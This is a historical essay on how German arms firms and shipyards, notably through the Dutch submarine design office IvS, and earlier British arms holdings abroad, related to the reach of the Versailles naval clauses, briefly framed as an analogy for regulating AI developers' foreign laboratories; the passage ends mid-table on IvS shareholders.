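# Armament firms' foreign subsidiaries, German evasion of the Versailles naval limits, and AI developers abroad

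## What the Treaty of Versailles forbade, and whom it bound

The Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty between Germany and the Allied powers of the First World War, came into force on 10 January 1920. Part V cut the German army to 100,000 men, forbade an air force and left Germany a small navy with no submarines. Over the next fifteen years, several German arms firms continued forbidden kinds of work through companies in countries that had not signed the treaty. Shipyards designed submarines through a company in the Netherlands, and Krupp, the steel and gun maker, kept its gun designers in practice at the Swedish firm Bofors. Some companies that train AI models also run laboratories abroad, and governments now writing rules for these companies face a question that the treaty's drafters also faced, which is whether the rules should cover a company's work in other countries.

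The limits ended in 1935. On 16 March Hitler's government brought back conscription and, in a proclamation quoted in an ibiblio chronology, accused the victors of having already deserted their own obligations under the treaty. On 18 June Britain agreed to a German fleet of 35 percent of its own tonnage, or 45 percent for submarines. That agreement made the naval clauses obsolete, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, although they technically stayed in force for the other parties. The German Navy commissioned its first new submarine on 29 June. No shipyard could have designed and built one from nothing in the three and a half months since the March proclamation. The preparation had gone on for years, much of it abroad. Whether it broke the treaty depends on the treaty's wording, which is narrower than its reputation suggests.

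### The naval limits

In the U.S. State Department's annotated treaty text, *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, Article 181 limits the size of the fleet and Article 190 limits new ships. Germany could build a warship only to replace a commissioned ship that had reached a set age or sunk.

| Class | Ships in commission | Largest replacement | Age at replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 6 | 10,000 tons | 20 years |
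| Light cruisers | 6 | 6,000 tons | 20 years |
| Destroyers | 12 | 800 tons | 15 years |
| Torpedo boats | 12 | 200 tons | 15 years |
| Submarines | 0 | none allowed | – |

Article 183 limited the whole navy, including shore staff, to 15,000 people, of whom no more than 1,500 could be officers or warrant officers. Article 185 made Germany surrender eight battleships, eight light cruisers, 42 destroyers and 50 torpedo boats, in addition to the ships the Allies had already interned.

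These numerical limits could be partly offset by clever design even in ships built in Germany. In June 1928 Germany laid down the first of its "pocket battleships". According to the State Department, electric welding and other weight-saving methods gave these ships striking power comparable to a battleship's within the 10,000-ton limit.

The treaty banned submarines outright instead of limiting them to a set number. Article 188 gave Germany one month to hand over every submarine, along with its submarine salvage vessels and docks, and three months to break up the boats still under construction. Article 189 allowed Germany to use the engines and other material from broken-up warships only for industrial or commercial purposes, and barred it from selling them abroad. Article 191 forbade "the construction or acquisition of any submarine, even for commercial purposes" in Germany. The article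 mentioned commercial purposes because Germany had sent an unarmed cargo submarine across the Atlantic in 1916.

### How far each article reached

A treaty binds states, so Krupp and a naval engineer in Kiel had no obligations under Part V until German law imposed them. This is why Article 211 gave Germany three months to bring its laws into line with the treaty. Each article below is therefore a promise by the German government to refrain from something or to stop others from doing it.

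The difference is whose acts the promise covered. A territorial rule applies to acts done inside a country, whoever does them. A nationality rule applies to a country's citizens or companies wherever they act. An ownership rule applies to a company because of who owns it or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells or offers a product in a country, wherever the maker is.

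Article 191 reads as a territorial rule. It would have covered a Swede building a submarine in Kiel but not a German building one in Sweden. This reading depends on the English words "in Germany", and the treaty's closing clause, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Miscellaneous provisions (Art. 434 to 440)*, makes the French and English texts equally authentic, so the French must support it too. Article 190 has no geographical limit. It forbids "Germany" to construct or acquire any warship outside the replacement list, so the German Navy could not lawfully have ordered a submarine even from a foreign yard. Article 190 is harder to apply to a private German firm that helped a foreign navy obtain a submarine, since Germany itself would acquire nothing. The argument for a breach is stronger if the German Navy was secretly paying for the work.

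Neither article mentions design, but the army's part of the treaty does, in the Harvard Law School Library's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919). Article 168 allowed arms manufacture only in works whose location the Allies had approved, and it closed every other place used for the "manufacture, preparation, storage or design" of weapons, ammunition or other war material. An unapproved office designing submarines in Kiel fell under this article if a submarine counts as war material. The article names no country, but approving some factories and closing the rest makes sense only in places where the German government could close them, so this rule too is in effect territorial.

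Article 170 banned the import of arms into Germany and the "manufacture for, and export to, foreign countries" of arms of every kind. The import ban worked much like a market-access rule, since it kept out foreign arms whoever had made them. The ban on manufacture and export removed the foreign trade that could otherwise have sustained a large gun maker while its home market was tiny. This second ban seems to cover only manufacture in Germany, because export can only mean export from Germany and the preceding sentence is about importing into it. A lawyer could argue that the ban followed German firms abroad, on the grounds that Article 170 deliberately omits the phrase "in German territory", which its naval counterpart, Article 192, includes, but that reading seems strained.

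Article 179 is the only true nationality rule among these articles. Germany agreed to send no military, naval or air mission abroad, and to take "appropriate measures" to prevent German nationals from leaving to enrol in a foreign army, navy or air service, to help train one, or to give military instruction in any foreign country. In the second paragraph, the Allied powers agreed not to employ Germans as military, naval or aeronautic instructors, with an exception for the French Foreign Legion. The list of parties in the *Treaty of Versailles* includes Japan but not the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain or Argentina, so those four countries had made no such promise. The article was also not well observed in practice. The U.S. State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)* notes that German officers "frequently found employment abroad in military missions", and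 lists missions in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador as late as 1939.

Set against particular acts, the articles come out as follows.

| Act | Article that reaches it |
|---|---|
| A yard in Kiel builds a submarine for the German Navy | 190 and 191 |
| A yard in Kiel builds a submarine for a foreign navy | 191, and probably 170 |
| An unapproved office in Kiel draws plans for a submarine | 168, if a submarine is war material |
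| The German Navy buys a submarine from a foreign yard | 190 |
| A German officer trains submarine crews for a neutral navy | 179, which binds Germany but not the neutral |
| A German engineer in a neutral country designs a submarine for a foreign navy | none in express terms |
| A German shipyard owns shares in the company that employs this engineer | none in express terms |

The treaty did not stop a German engineer from designing submarines in a neutral country. Its articles on building and design applied only on German soil, and its article on Germans abroad covered only enlistment, training and instruction, not drawing a pressure hull for a private employer. But a navy that bought a new type of submarine needed someone to teach the crew to dive it, and a German who stayed on to do that was giving naval instruction in a foreign country, which Germany had promised to prevent.

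One can fairly object to reading the treaty this literally. Part V opens with Germany's undertaking "strictly to observe" its clauses, and a government that arranges for forbidden work to continue in a neighbouring country is hardly observing them in good faith. The objection is strongest where the German state itself organised or paid for the work, and much weaker where a firm simply took foreign business that no article mentioned. Lawyers and judges argued over the reach of these articles long after they had lapsed.

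The drafters wrote ownership rules elsewhere in the treaty. The economist Keynes pointed out in *The economic consequences of the peace* that the clause handing over Germany's merchant fleet included ships "owned by Germans but flying other flags". Another clause, reproduced in Valka.cz's *Versaillská mírová smlouva*, required Germany to cede to France the docks and warehouses that German companies had owned in the port of Rotterdam, together with any German shares in them. Although Rotterdam was in a neutral country that had not signed the treaty, the clause could work because it placed the duty on Germany, which had power over the owners. A similar clause could have required Germany to make its citizens give up, or never acquire, shares in foreign arms works, but none of the arms articles discussed here does this.

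One likely reason for this omission, though this is a guess, is that the Allies thought of disarmament as the removal of physical things. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the U.S. arms control agency, quote the diary of Lord Bertie, the British ambassador in Paris, on an Anglo-French understanding of April 1915. Bertie wanted "destruction of all their war-plant and weapon-producing factories" and the disbanding of the German forces. Most of Part V takes a similar approach. It limits the numbers of ships and guns and closes factories, but contains little about what German engineers knew.

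### The control commissions

Three Inter-Allied commissions, one each for the army, navy and air clauses, supervised German disarmament. Their formal powers were broad. Under Article 205 (U.S. State Department, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*), they could visit "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. The German government had to attach a representative to each commission, supply any documents the commission requested, provide labour for demolition and pay all the costs. The army commission cost Germany almost 22 million gold marks, and the naval commission nearly 4 million.

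Under Article 209, the naval commission was to visit the building yards, watch the breaking-up of unfinished ships, and take delivery of the surface fleet and the submarines. It could also demand the designs of warships and the details and models of guns, torpedoes and mines. But its right of entry ended at the German frontier. It could ask the German government about a drawing office in a neutral country, but would then depend on that government for the answer.

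The commissions were also temporary by design. Article 203 gave them charge of those clauses "for the execution of which a time-limit is prescribed", meaning the surrenders and demolitions that Germany had to finish by a certain date. The ban on building submarines had no such date and was meant to last indefinitely. Article 209 made the naval commission the Allies' representative in all matters concerning the naval clauses, so it is the better basis for saying that the commission could police the ban. The commission had little time to do so, since it dissolved on 30 September 1924. The air commission stopped work in March 1922, though a smaller committee carried on until 1926, and the army commission left on 31 January 1927.

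After that the Allies had Article 213, which required Germany to assist any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations voted for. In September 1924, just as the naval commission was closing, the Council drew up a scheme that required at least three experts of different nationalities for each local inquiry. It later gave them wide rights of entry and search. In June 1925 the Council asked Germany and the other defeated states to confirm that they would cooperate, but they gave no such assurance. The Council never used the power on Germany, which became a member of the Council in 1926. From October 1924 until the naval clauses lapsed in 1935, no standing body of inspectors checked German shipyards for submarine work, let alone foreign ones.

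### Parents, subsidiaries and Krupp

The arrangements that German firms made abroad rested on ordinary company law. A company is formed by registration under the law of a country, which then treats it as a legal person that can own property, employ people, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its shareholders usually get votes and part of the profits, but they do not own the company's machines or drawings and are generally not liable for its debts.

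A parent company controls another company, its subsidiary, by holding shares in it. The two are separate legal persons even if the parent makes every decision, because a company acquires legal personality through registration. Courts sometimes disregard this separation, typically in cases of fraud, but they treat doing so as an exception.

Suppose a shipyard in Kiel founds a company in Rotterdam. The new company is Dutch, so Dutch law governs what it may build or design. A German statute that bans submarine work in Germany does not apply to it, and a statute addressed to German companies probably does not either. The Netherlands, as the host state, could forbid the work. Germany, as the home state, could order the Kiel yard to sell its shares in the company or appoint different directors. This second route was weak for the Allies because it depended on the German government using its power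 over German owners to keep Germany disarmed.

A cross-border holding is any block of shares that a firm in one country owns in a firm in another. The owner is not always seeking control, and the block may be too small to give it. Firms can also work together without owning shares in each other, through a licence agreement that lets one make the other's designs, usually in return for payment or technical information. A front company is one whose registered owners or stated purpose hide who directs it and why. In law it may look exactly like an honest subsidiary, so an inspector often cannot tell the two apart from the register alone.

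Krupp had reason to care about all of these. The family firm, based in Essen in the Ruhr, was Germany's most famous maker of guns and armour plate. It also owned the Germaniawerft shipyard in Kiel, which had built the Imperial Navy's first submarine in 1906. The treaty barred the yard from building submarines and left the gun works with a very small market at home and no lawful exports. After the Second World War, an American court at Nuremberg tried the firm's owner and senior managers. The published record of the case, the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume IX*, reprints Articles 190 and 191.

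## Vickers-Terni, Japan Steel Works and other arms factories owned from abroad, from 1905

Before 1914 Krupp avoided owning factories abroad. The German government asked the firm in 1908 and 1912 to invest in Italy, then Germany's ally, but Krupp's managers refused. They preferred to export from Essen, compete on quality and keep the firm's technology away from foreign partners, according to the economic historian Segreto in *La industria de armamento y el desarrollo económico italiano (1861-1939)* (1993).

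Armstrong and Vickers, the two largest British arms firms, instead built or bought into arms works in Italy, Austria-Hungary and Japan in the decades before the war. British law hardly restricted this business. Marchisio (2012), in *Battleships and Dividends*, a thesis on the British and Italian arms industries, found only one British provision aimed specifically at the arms trade. It dated from 1900 and let the government stop exports that an enemy might use against British forces. Governments do not appear to have used it before 1914. They expected wars to be short and thought that the fleets already afloat would decide them. They also saw some benefit in foreign orders, which kept a firm's workshops busy in quiet years and so gave it spare capacity for a war.

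A holding abroad can transfer skill to the host country, earn income from that country's arms programme, or hide work forbidden at home. One holding may do all three, but each needs its own evidence. For example, proof that engineers travelled to a foreign works shows that skill moved but is not evidence of concealment.

The main British holdings were as follows.

| Works | British owner and date of entry | British share | How it ended |
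|---|---|---|---|
| Pozzuoli, near Naples: naval guns | Armstrong, 1880s | full control | Italian government seized the site in 1928 |
| Ansaldo, Genoa: warships | Armstrong, 1903 | half | partners separated by 1910 |
| Vickers-Terni, La Spezia: guns | Vickers, 1905 | 22.5 or 30 percent | Vickers left in 1934 |
| Whitehead, Fiume: torpedoes | Vickers and Armstrong, 1906 | 51 percent | requisitioned in 1914, liquidated after the war |
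| Japan Steel Works, Muroran: steel and guns | Vickers and Armstrong, 1907 | uncertain | uncertain |

### Vickers-Terni

The Italian state helped set up the steelmaker Terni in 1884 to secure a supply of steel for its armed forces. By 1905 Terni also controlled the Odero and Orlando shipyards. It could build a warship's hull, engines and armour, but not its guns. The only factory in Italy able to make large naval guns was Armstrong's at Pozzuoli.

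Terni first discussed a gun factory with the French firm Schneider in 1901. In 1902 it offered to buy half of Pozzuoli, but the talks failed because both sides wanted to run the plant. Armstrong then bought half of Ansaldo, Terni's main Italian rival, and Terni's directors feared that Ansaldo would get priority for Pozzuoli's guns. So in the summer of 1905 they agreed to found a new company with Vickers, which had never won large Italian orders.

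Vickers-Terni began with a capital of 2.5 million lire. Its shareholders were Terni, Vickers, the two shipyards, and the shipbuilders Attilio Odero and Giuseppe Orlando as individuals. Albert Vickers became chairman of a board with an Italian majority. The British held a minority stake, which Marchisio puts at 22.5 percent of the initial capital and Segreto at 30 percent.

Terni mainly wanted technical knowledge from Vickers. Vickers supplied drawings and patents and trained the new company's engineers and technicians in Britain. In return it received a royalty of 10 percent of the annual net profit on top of its dividends. If the company had paid out all its profits, Vickers would have collected between 30 and 37 percent of them, depending on which figure for its stake is right. Vickers also kept the right to veto sales abroad, so the new factory needed its consent to compete with it for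 foreign orders.

The Italian government wanted guns made in Italy, and it had used foreign firms to produce arms there before. In the 1880s it gave the German torpedo maker Schwartzkopff a large contract on condition that the firm open a factory in Venice. Between 1905 and 1913 the Italian navy spent more than 140 million lire on guns, other armaments and torpedoes, and only 2.2 million of that went to firms abroad.

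In 1900 Armstrong's directors complained in their minutes that their Italian factory at Pozzuoli was losing orders because it was "rightly or wrongly considered a foreign firm". A joint company with an Italian majority, such as Vickers-Terni, avoided that objection. Armstrong's managers later said that the Italian government had favoured Vickers-Terni partly to depend less on Pozzuoli.

Vickers-Terni took years to acquire the necessary skill. Italian bureaucracy delayed construction at La Spezia until 1908, and the factory completed its first guns only in 1912. When the navy ordered thirteen 305 mm guns for the battleship *Andrea Doria* in 1910, Vickers had to make them in Britain. Vickers-Terni also struggled to find capable mechanics and recruited many from Orlando's yard in Livorno. By 1914 its capital had grown to 15 million lire, most of it from the Italian shareholders.

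The factory also worked on designs from outside Vickers. In 1912 the Italian army chose a field gun by the French designer Déport, and a consortium of 27 companies won the order. Vickers-Terni and Terni led the consortium, according to the Italian Ministry of Defence. Deliveries began in 1914, after long delays.

The holding brought its British owner disappointingly little income. The work that Vickers-Terni passed on to Vickers from Italian government contracts accounted for only 2.09 percent of Vickers's foreign receipts between 1903 and 1916. Segreto titled an earlier article on these investments *More Trouble Than Profit* (1985). He thinks Vickers put in too little money, took part in management only formally and supervised the company poorly. In his view, the small stakes that had made Vickers welcome to nationalist governments before 1914 left it too weak to defend its position afterwards.

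In the 1920s Terni reorganised and absorbed Vickers-Terni. Vickers had financial troubles and could not buy enough new shares to keep its influence. The two firms extended their technical agreement to 1930, but Vickers now received a royalty of 1 or 2 percent on contracts instead of a tenth of all profits. Terni increasingly ignored the agreement and often bid against Vickers for foreign orders. Vickers left in 1934, by which time the Italian state controlled Terni through its industrial holding company, IRI.

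By then Vickers's managers counted Odero-Terni-Orlando, the group that had grown out of Terni and Vickers-Terni, among their main competitors in warship building. In 1930 Italian yards were building warships worth about £7 million for foreign governments, compared with £775,000 in British yards. The skill that Vickers had passed on was part of the reason, but Segreto credits Italian export finance more than better ships. Foreign buyers could spread their payments over up to nine years, while the Italian yard received its money at once.

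### Japan Steel Works

After its war with Russia in 1904–05, Japan tried to make more of its own weapons. The navy's own arsenals led that effort, according to Nagura's project on naval weapons supply, *日露・第一次大戦期における海軍兵器の供給をめぐる国家と企業*. The navy also gained a private supplier in Japan Steel Works, founded in 1907 with Vickers and Armstrong among its shareholders. The company's mill at Muroran, Hokkaido, was mainly meant to make gun barrels for the navy, according to Asia Sentinel's *One Steel Mill Holds Key to the Nuclear Revival* (2008). The company's own guide gives a more general reason, that Japan needed superior steel to catch up with Europe and the United States.

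The Japanese partner was Hokkaido Colliery and Steamship, a coal company whose railway the state had recently bought, and the project put it under heavy strain. In the first half of 1910 it could not repay a loan from the Mitsui Bank, and its directors all resigned. The Mitsui group then rebuilt its finances. According to the summary in 宮下 (1994), *日露戦後北海道炭礦汽船株式会社の経営危機*, earlier historians blamed the crisis on the cost of investing in Japan Steel Works and an ironworks at Wanishi, and on a slump in coal.

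*Guns for Japan*, a London dispatch in the Otago Witness in March 1909, reported that Armstrong and Vickers had almost finished building a steel works in Japan for forging guns. It added that the Japanese government intended to buy the works and that the Japanese admiralty would run it with the help of English experts. The government seems not to have bought it, since the company still had British shareholders during the First World War. The dispatch is better evidence of what the Japanese navy wanted, which was to manage its own gun forge and have British experts teach its staff.

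Even with the factory at Muroran, Japan still relied on British shipyards at first. The navy ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from Vickers to learn the newest construction methods. Japan Steel Works then grew rapidly during the First World War boom, according to a summary of Nagura's research in the *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1998) on KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research. Armstrong and Vickers were busy with the war in Europe and largely withdrew from both technical assistance and top management. Japan thus kept the factory and what its staff had learned, while the foreign owners' influence shrank.

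The British firms may have kept their shares. Nagura's history of the company and its British shareholders, reviewed in Ishii (2001), *Bunji Nagura, The History of a Munition‐Steel Company and Anglo‐Japanese Relations*, covers 1907 to 1952, so some British connection probably lasted through the 1920s and 1930s. None of this evidence establishes the size of the British stake in 1907 or when it ended. Ordinary trade also continued. KAKEN lists a paper on arms exports to Japan in the 1930s by Vickers-Armstrongs, which the two firms formed when they merged in 1927.

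Naval disarmament reduced demand for the mill's main product. Japan Steel Works had acquired blast furnaces when it merged with Hokkaido Iron Works in 1919, and they were expensive to keep when orders fell. The company gave them up in 1931 and kept the forge, according to the Shashi's *Divesting steelmaking and mining, and retreating to the forge (1931)*. The Shashi is a partly machine-compiled site on company histories, so this account needs confirmation.

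### The Whitehead works at Fiume

Robert Whitehead, an English engineer, developed the self-propelled torpedo at Fiume, a port in the Hungarian half of Austria-Hungary (now Rijeka, Croatia). By 1913 the Whitehead factory there was making 1,200 torpedoes a year, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. The factory's own drawings show that its customers had included France, Russia, Japan, Norway and Argentina (Petrucci, 2018, *The “Italian Period” of the Whitehead Torpedo Factory of Fiume (Rijeka)*).

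Whitehead died in November 1905. The next year Vickers and Armstrong bought 51 percent of the company and took over its management. Petrucci writes that the British government pressed them to do so. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, names the same two buyers, while Segreto adds the British shipbuilder John Brown as a third. Either way, British firms controlled the works in 1914. Between 1912 and 1914 the works supplied 341 torpedoes of a single type to Austria-Hungary, which was soon at war with Britain.

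In July 1914 the Austro-Hungarian authorities requisitioned the factory and put it under military control. They suspended its foreign contracts and gave its finished and unfinished torpedoes to the Austro-Hungarian and German forces. The Italian navy lost its torpedoes too, although Italy was still formally an ally. According to NavWeaps, the authorities also imprisoned the British manager. When Italy entered the war in 1915, the factory was too exposed to attack from the sea, so production moved inland to St Pölten, west of Vienna.

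The House of Commons discussed the matter on 5 May 1915, after the Austrian navy announced that its submarine U5 had sunk the French cruiser *Léon Gambetta*. Hansard (1915) records that the Labour member Philip Snowden asked whether the Whitehead works had built the submarine, and whether five of the Hungarian company's seven directors had been British when war broke out. Thomas Macnamara, answering for the Admiralty, confirmed that the submarine came from Fiume but said the Admiralty had no information about the company's ownership.

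That answer is hard to reconcile with Petrucci's account, in which the British government had pressed for the purchase only nine years earlier. Macnamara may have been avoiding an embarrassing question, or Petrucci may overstate the government's role. The figure of five British directors comes only from Snowden's question.

By then the owners could do almost nothing, because the host state had taken control of the factory and its staff. To keep torpedoes from the Austro-Hungarian navy, they would have had to refuse its orders or move work to Whitehead's branch at Weymouth in England before July 1914. They would have lost a large customer, and the state might have seized the factory sooner. Nothing suggests that they considered doing this, and British policy at the time gave them no reason to.

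During the war, Whitehead's other factories also supplied torpedoes to the countries where they were located, regardless of who owned the shares. The French government used the Saint-Tropez works, opened in 1913, for its own needs, and the Italian government did the same with the Naples works, opened in 1914.

After the war the British government encouraged Vickers and Armstrong to keep the Fiume works and to buy the shipyard next door. They gave up after the Italian nationalist Gabriele D'Annunzio and his followers occupied the city in September 1919, and all three factories went into liquidation. In January 1924 a company under Giuseppe Orlando, one of the founders of Vickers-Terni, leased the Fiume works from the liquidator and restarted it.

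The sale should have included the drawings of a new 450 mm torpedo that Whitehead's engineers had worked on at St Pölten, but the drawings never turned up. The design staff's knowledge, however, had stayed in Fiume after the British owners lost the factory. The former technical director, Karl Hassenteufel, was still there, and he helped the new company resume the design and build two samples. By 1932 the company had a large order from the Soviet navy.

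### Whether the holdings evaded a naval limit

Unlike the German firms of the 1920s, the owners of these holdings could not have set them up to evade a naval treaty, because no treaty limited the British, Italian or Japanese fleets in 1905 or 1907. They could have used the holdings that way only after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy accepted limits on their battleships and aircraft carriers.

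There is no sign that Vickers did so in Italy. It was losing its influence over Terni by then, and no navy could have hidden a battleship in another country's yard for long. A parent company could more easily have hidden design work or gun trials. Segreto reports nothing of the kind, but historians who rely on company minutes may miss what the directors chose to leave out. Marchisio's study ends in 1914 and does not cover this period.

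Japan Steel Works shows that a transfer of skill can take decades to matter. Its mill at Muroran forged the 18-inch guns of the *Yamato*, according to Asia Sentinel. The Washington treaty had limited battleships' guns to 16 inches, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936, and laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937. The treaty had not limited the forges that made the guns, so Vickers and Armstrong had helped Japan acquire a capability that it could use for larger guns once the treaty lapsed. It is uncertain how much their help still counted after thirty years, because Japanese engineers had run the mill with little British assistance since the First World War.

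The Italian case closest to evasion involved Krupp. In the 1920s Ansaldo needed outside help with its guns and had found Schneider's inadequate, so it turned to Krupp for what Segreto describes as strictly technical reasons. Krupp agreed enthusiastically because it saw a way round the restrictions of the Treaty of Versailles, which Italy had helped impose. An Italian factory could make a Krupp gun without breaking the ban on German manufacture for export, provided that Krupp's designers worked somewhere Article 168 allowed.

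Krupp did not need to own any part of Ansaldo for this. Earlier transfers from other countries had made Ansaldo a suitable partner. By 1914, after years of help from Armstrong, Vickers and Schneider, Italian firms could manufacture nearly everything the country's forces needed, but they were still poor at designing artillery. After 1920, Krupp had experienced designers but could lawfully build very little. So the British holdings may have helped a German firm indirectly, by leaving skilled factories in a country where German arms designers could find work. This is an inference from the timing, and no document shows that Krupp chose Italy for that reason.

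Krupp already earned money from foreign arms programmes through patents. Arming All Sides' *Vickers and Krupp* (2014), a campaign website's account, describes royalties that Krupp received from 1896 on each ton of armour plate made by Harvey United Steel, an international cartel that included Terni. Krupp also had a claim to royalties on shells that the British government bought, because their fuzes used a Krupp patent. This income came from ordinary licences that predated any limit on German arms, so it is not evidence of a secret alliance.

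Two other German businesses worked in Italy in the 1920s. Siemens, the electrical company, founded a subsidiary there in 1927 to sell warship fire-control equipment to the Italian navy. The aircraft designer Claude Dornier had an agreement with an Italian company that built metal aircraft from 1923 and sold them to the Dutch, Spanish and Soviet forces, among others. Segreto gives commercial reasons for both. Either arrangement could also have kept German engineers in practice at work that the treaty restricted at home, but showing this would require evidence of who did the designing and where, not just of who owned the companies.

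Expertise could also move abroad without a lasting business tie, as when Japan bought German submarine plans in 1920. Krupp, however, acquired shares in the Swedish firm Bofors, the kind of foreign partnership its managers had refused before the war.

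## How German shipyards set up a submarine design company in the Netherlands, 1919–1925

By mid-1919 the German Navy and shipyards had closed all their submarine design offices and destroyed many of the drawings, according to Rössler's history of the offices, *Die deutschen Uboot-Konstruktionsbüros* (1997). The navy's own technical office for submarines had employed 157 people in the spring of 1917. Their knowledge would soon become outdated unless they had submarines to design, and nobody in Germany could lawfully order one.

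During the war, the navy's Submarine Inspectorate in Kiel produced most of the submarine designs, and private yards turned them into working drawings. Krupp's Germaniawerft had more design experience than the other private yards. Before 1914, its design office, where the naval architect Hans Techel had worked since 1907, designed submarines for foreign navies, including those of Russia, Norway and Austria-Hungary.

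### Blum's proposal and the sale to Japan

Ulrich Blum, a naval officer, had been the Submarine Inspectorate's military adviser. On 27 July 1919, a month after Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles and before it came into force, he proposed that Krupp set up a new office at Germaniawerft to draw submarine plans and sell them abroad through middlemen. Krupp turned the idea down for the time being but kept its submarine designers.

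Blum had worked through private channels before. In June 1916 he wrote to Arno Spindler, who handled submarine matters at the Imperial Naval Office in Berlin, about an armoured submarine with 15 cm guns. An engineer at Germaniawerft had designed it without officially telling the yard's management. Rössler thinks the engineer was probably Techel. Blum asked Spindler to keep the letter and sketch quiet, and suggested that the Naval Office present the idea to the Inspectorate as its own question. Within six weeks the navy had ordered three such boats from Germaniawerft. Blum and Techel later became the directors of the Dutch company, and Spindler dealt with it on the navy's behalf.

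Krupp soon abandoned its caution. In 1920 Germaniawerft sold Japan the plans of U 142, a large submarine cruiser, and the Vulcan yard sold Japan the plans of U 117, a large minelayer. The German navy's command consented to both sales. Several designers from the two yards then went to Japan to advise on new submarines based on these plans, and Techel went to Kobe. Robert Bräutigam, a retired German officer, attended the first boats' trials as an adviser. During the war he had served on the commission that tested new submarines before the German navy accepted them.

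It is not clear how closely the Germans controlled the work in Japan. The prosecutors at the Krupp trial in Nuremberg relied on Schuessler's *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919–1935*, a secret history the German Navy issued in 1937. According to their summary in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947), Kawasaki built the boats under German supervision and Techel's "personal direction". But Rössler writes that Techel soon left Kobe for the Netherlands, where he advised on building the cruisers *Java* and *Sumatra*. *War prize German submarines, Yokosuka, c. 1920*, on the website Old Tokyo, describes the first four Japanese boats as virtual copies of German designs and dates their construction to 1926–1929. Techel was working in The Hague by then, so he could hardly have supervised the building in person, though he may well have directed the early design work.

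The prosecutors added that the officer at the trials reported what he saw to the German Admiralty. If so, the navy learned how a German design performed even though it didn't own the boat. But the sale was of existing plans, and the yards needed a customer for new submarines to keep a design office in practice.

### Argentina and the consortium

Argentina seemed to be that customer. In 1921 its navy hired three Germans to help it build up a submarine force. Karl Bartenbach had headed the commission that tested new submarines and then led the submarine flotillas in Flanders. Friedrich Schürer, a hull specialist, had been in charge of designs at the Submarine Inspectorate. Wilhelm Krankenhagen, also from the Inspectorate, was responsible for machinery.

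In December 1921 Bartenbach told Blum that Argentina was interested in building submarines to German plans. It had ten boats in mind and wanted to build them in its own yards. The German Navy's command knew of the project, and German yards would have needed its approval to sell any plans. The command asked Germaniawerft, AG Weser of Bremen and Vulcan to form a consortium and prepare their bids together.

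Rössler does not explain why the navy asked for a single bidder. One possible reason is that three yards competing for a few foreign orders would each have needed a design staff, and in 1921 none of them could have kept a large one busy. The yards evidently did not find it easy to agree, since the negotiations lasted until July 1922.

The Argentine plan came to nothing, but the consortium continued as NV Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding". Techel became technical director and Blum commercial director. The business was much like the one Krupp had refused three years earlier. The main differences were that three yards shared it and that it was to sell designs under its own Dutch name, rather than through middlemen as Blum had wanted.

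IvS began with very few people. Hugo Seligmann, who had joined Germaniawerft in 1904, came from Techel's old office, as did Georg Behrmann, Hugo Peine, Karl Knorre and a designer named Kayser. Richard Wagner, who had worked at Germaniawerft during the war, joined them in April 1923. AG Weser and Vulcan were equal partners with Krupp, but the core technical staff came from Krupp's yard, Germaniawerft.

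Rössler states that the founders chose the Dutch name, and planned to register the company in the Netherlands, to get round the Treaty of Versailles. Germaniawerft's existing Dutch business may have influenced the choice of country. The yard had supplied the plans for *Java* and *Sumatra* in 1915, and Techel had just been in the Netherlands to advise on the ships.

### Three years in Kiel

For its first three years, IvS was only nominally Dutch. The Dutch government refused to register it because its managers were German, and its designers kept working in Kiel.

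Rössler does not give the government's reason. One guess is that the Netherlands, though not bound by the treaty, wanted to avoid trouble with the Allies over a company that Germans openly ran. Blaupot ten Cate, a lawyer in The Hague, was then able to register the company under his own name. His success suggests that the government objected more to the German applicants than to submarine design, but it does not show whether Dutch officials knew whom he represented.

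The six designers moved to The Hague in the summer of 1925 with Leopold Bänder, who headed the engineering department, two colleagues, Rickmeier and Grieger, and a secretary, Miss Kreutzfeld. They took rooms in a commercial building on the corner of the Wagenstraat and the Gedempte Burgwal. Techel followed in February 1926, bringing the office to eleven people, compared with 157 in the navy's wartime technical office. It could preserve experience in designing a submarine as a whole, but it was far too small to replace the wartime organisation.

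The Nuremberg prosecutors placed the company in the Netherlands from 1922, and so did the navy's history, as the prosecutors reported it. The three years in Kiel matter because the design work was done on German soil, where Article 168 could apply to it. According to Rössler, the Allies also read Article 191's ban on building submarines as covering their design.

The foreign registration also did little to protect the designers from naval inspectors. IvS was in Kiel throughout the last two years of the Inter-Allied naval commission and left only after the commission had ended its work. The move did put the office out of reach of the army commission, which was still operating. Before that, the designers' best protection was probably that there were only about six of them and they needed little more than drawing tables.

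Being based in The Hague also had commercial advantages. A Dutch company could sign contracts with foreign navies and Dutch shipyards in its own name, whereas a German yard that offered to build submarines for export would have made its breach of the treaty public. The title of De Groot's history of the company, *Ein Wolf im Schafspelz* ("a wolf in sheep's clothing", 2021), fits the company of 1925, which had a Dutch lawyer's name on the register, better than the earlier office in Kiel, which had not yet managed to obtain Dutch cover.

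### The navy's money and shares

The founders had given IvS very little capital. Its finances improved around the time of the move, when it won its first important order, two submarines for Turkey based on a slightly altered German wartime design. The German Navy contributed 1 million reichsmarks towards the order. The money came from a secret fund of its Sea Transport Division under Captain Lohmann, whose illegal dealings later became public.

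The navy made the payment through another company, Mentor Bilanz GmbH, which it founded in Berlin on 1 July 1925. The company claimed to offer auditing, financial transactions and business advice. Robert Moraht, a former submarine commander, managed it. Mentor Bilanz shared the building of the navy's weapons department with TEBEG, another front company, which planned and procured war equipment beyond what the treaty allowed. Lohmann's division financed both companies.

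Mentor Bilanz passed the navy's money to IvS and became its fourth shareholder. The shares were then as follows.

| Shareholder | Share of IvS |
|---|---|
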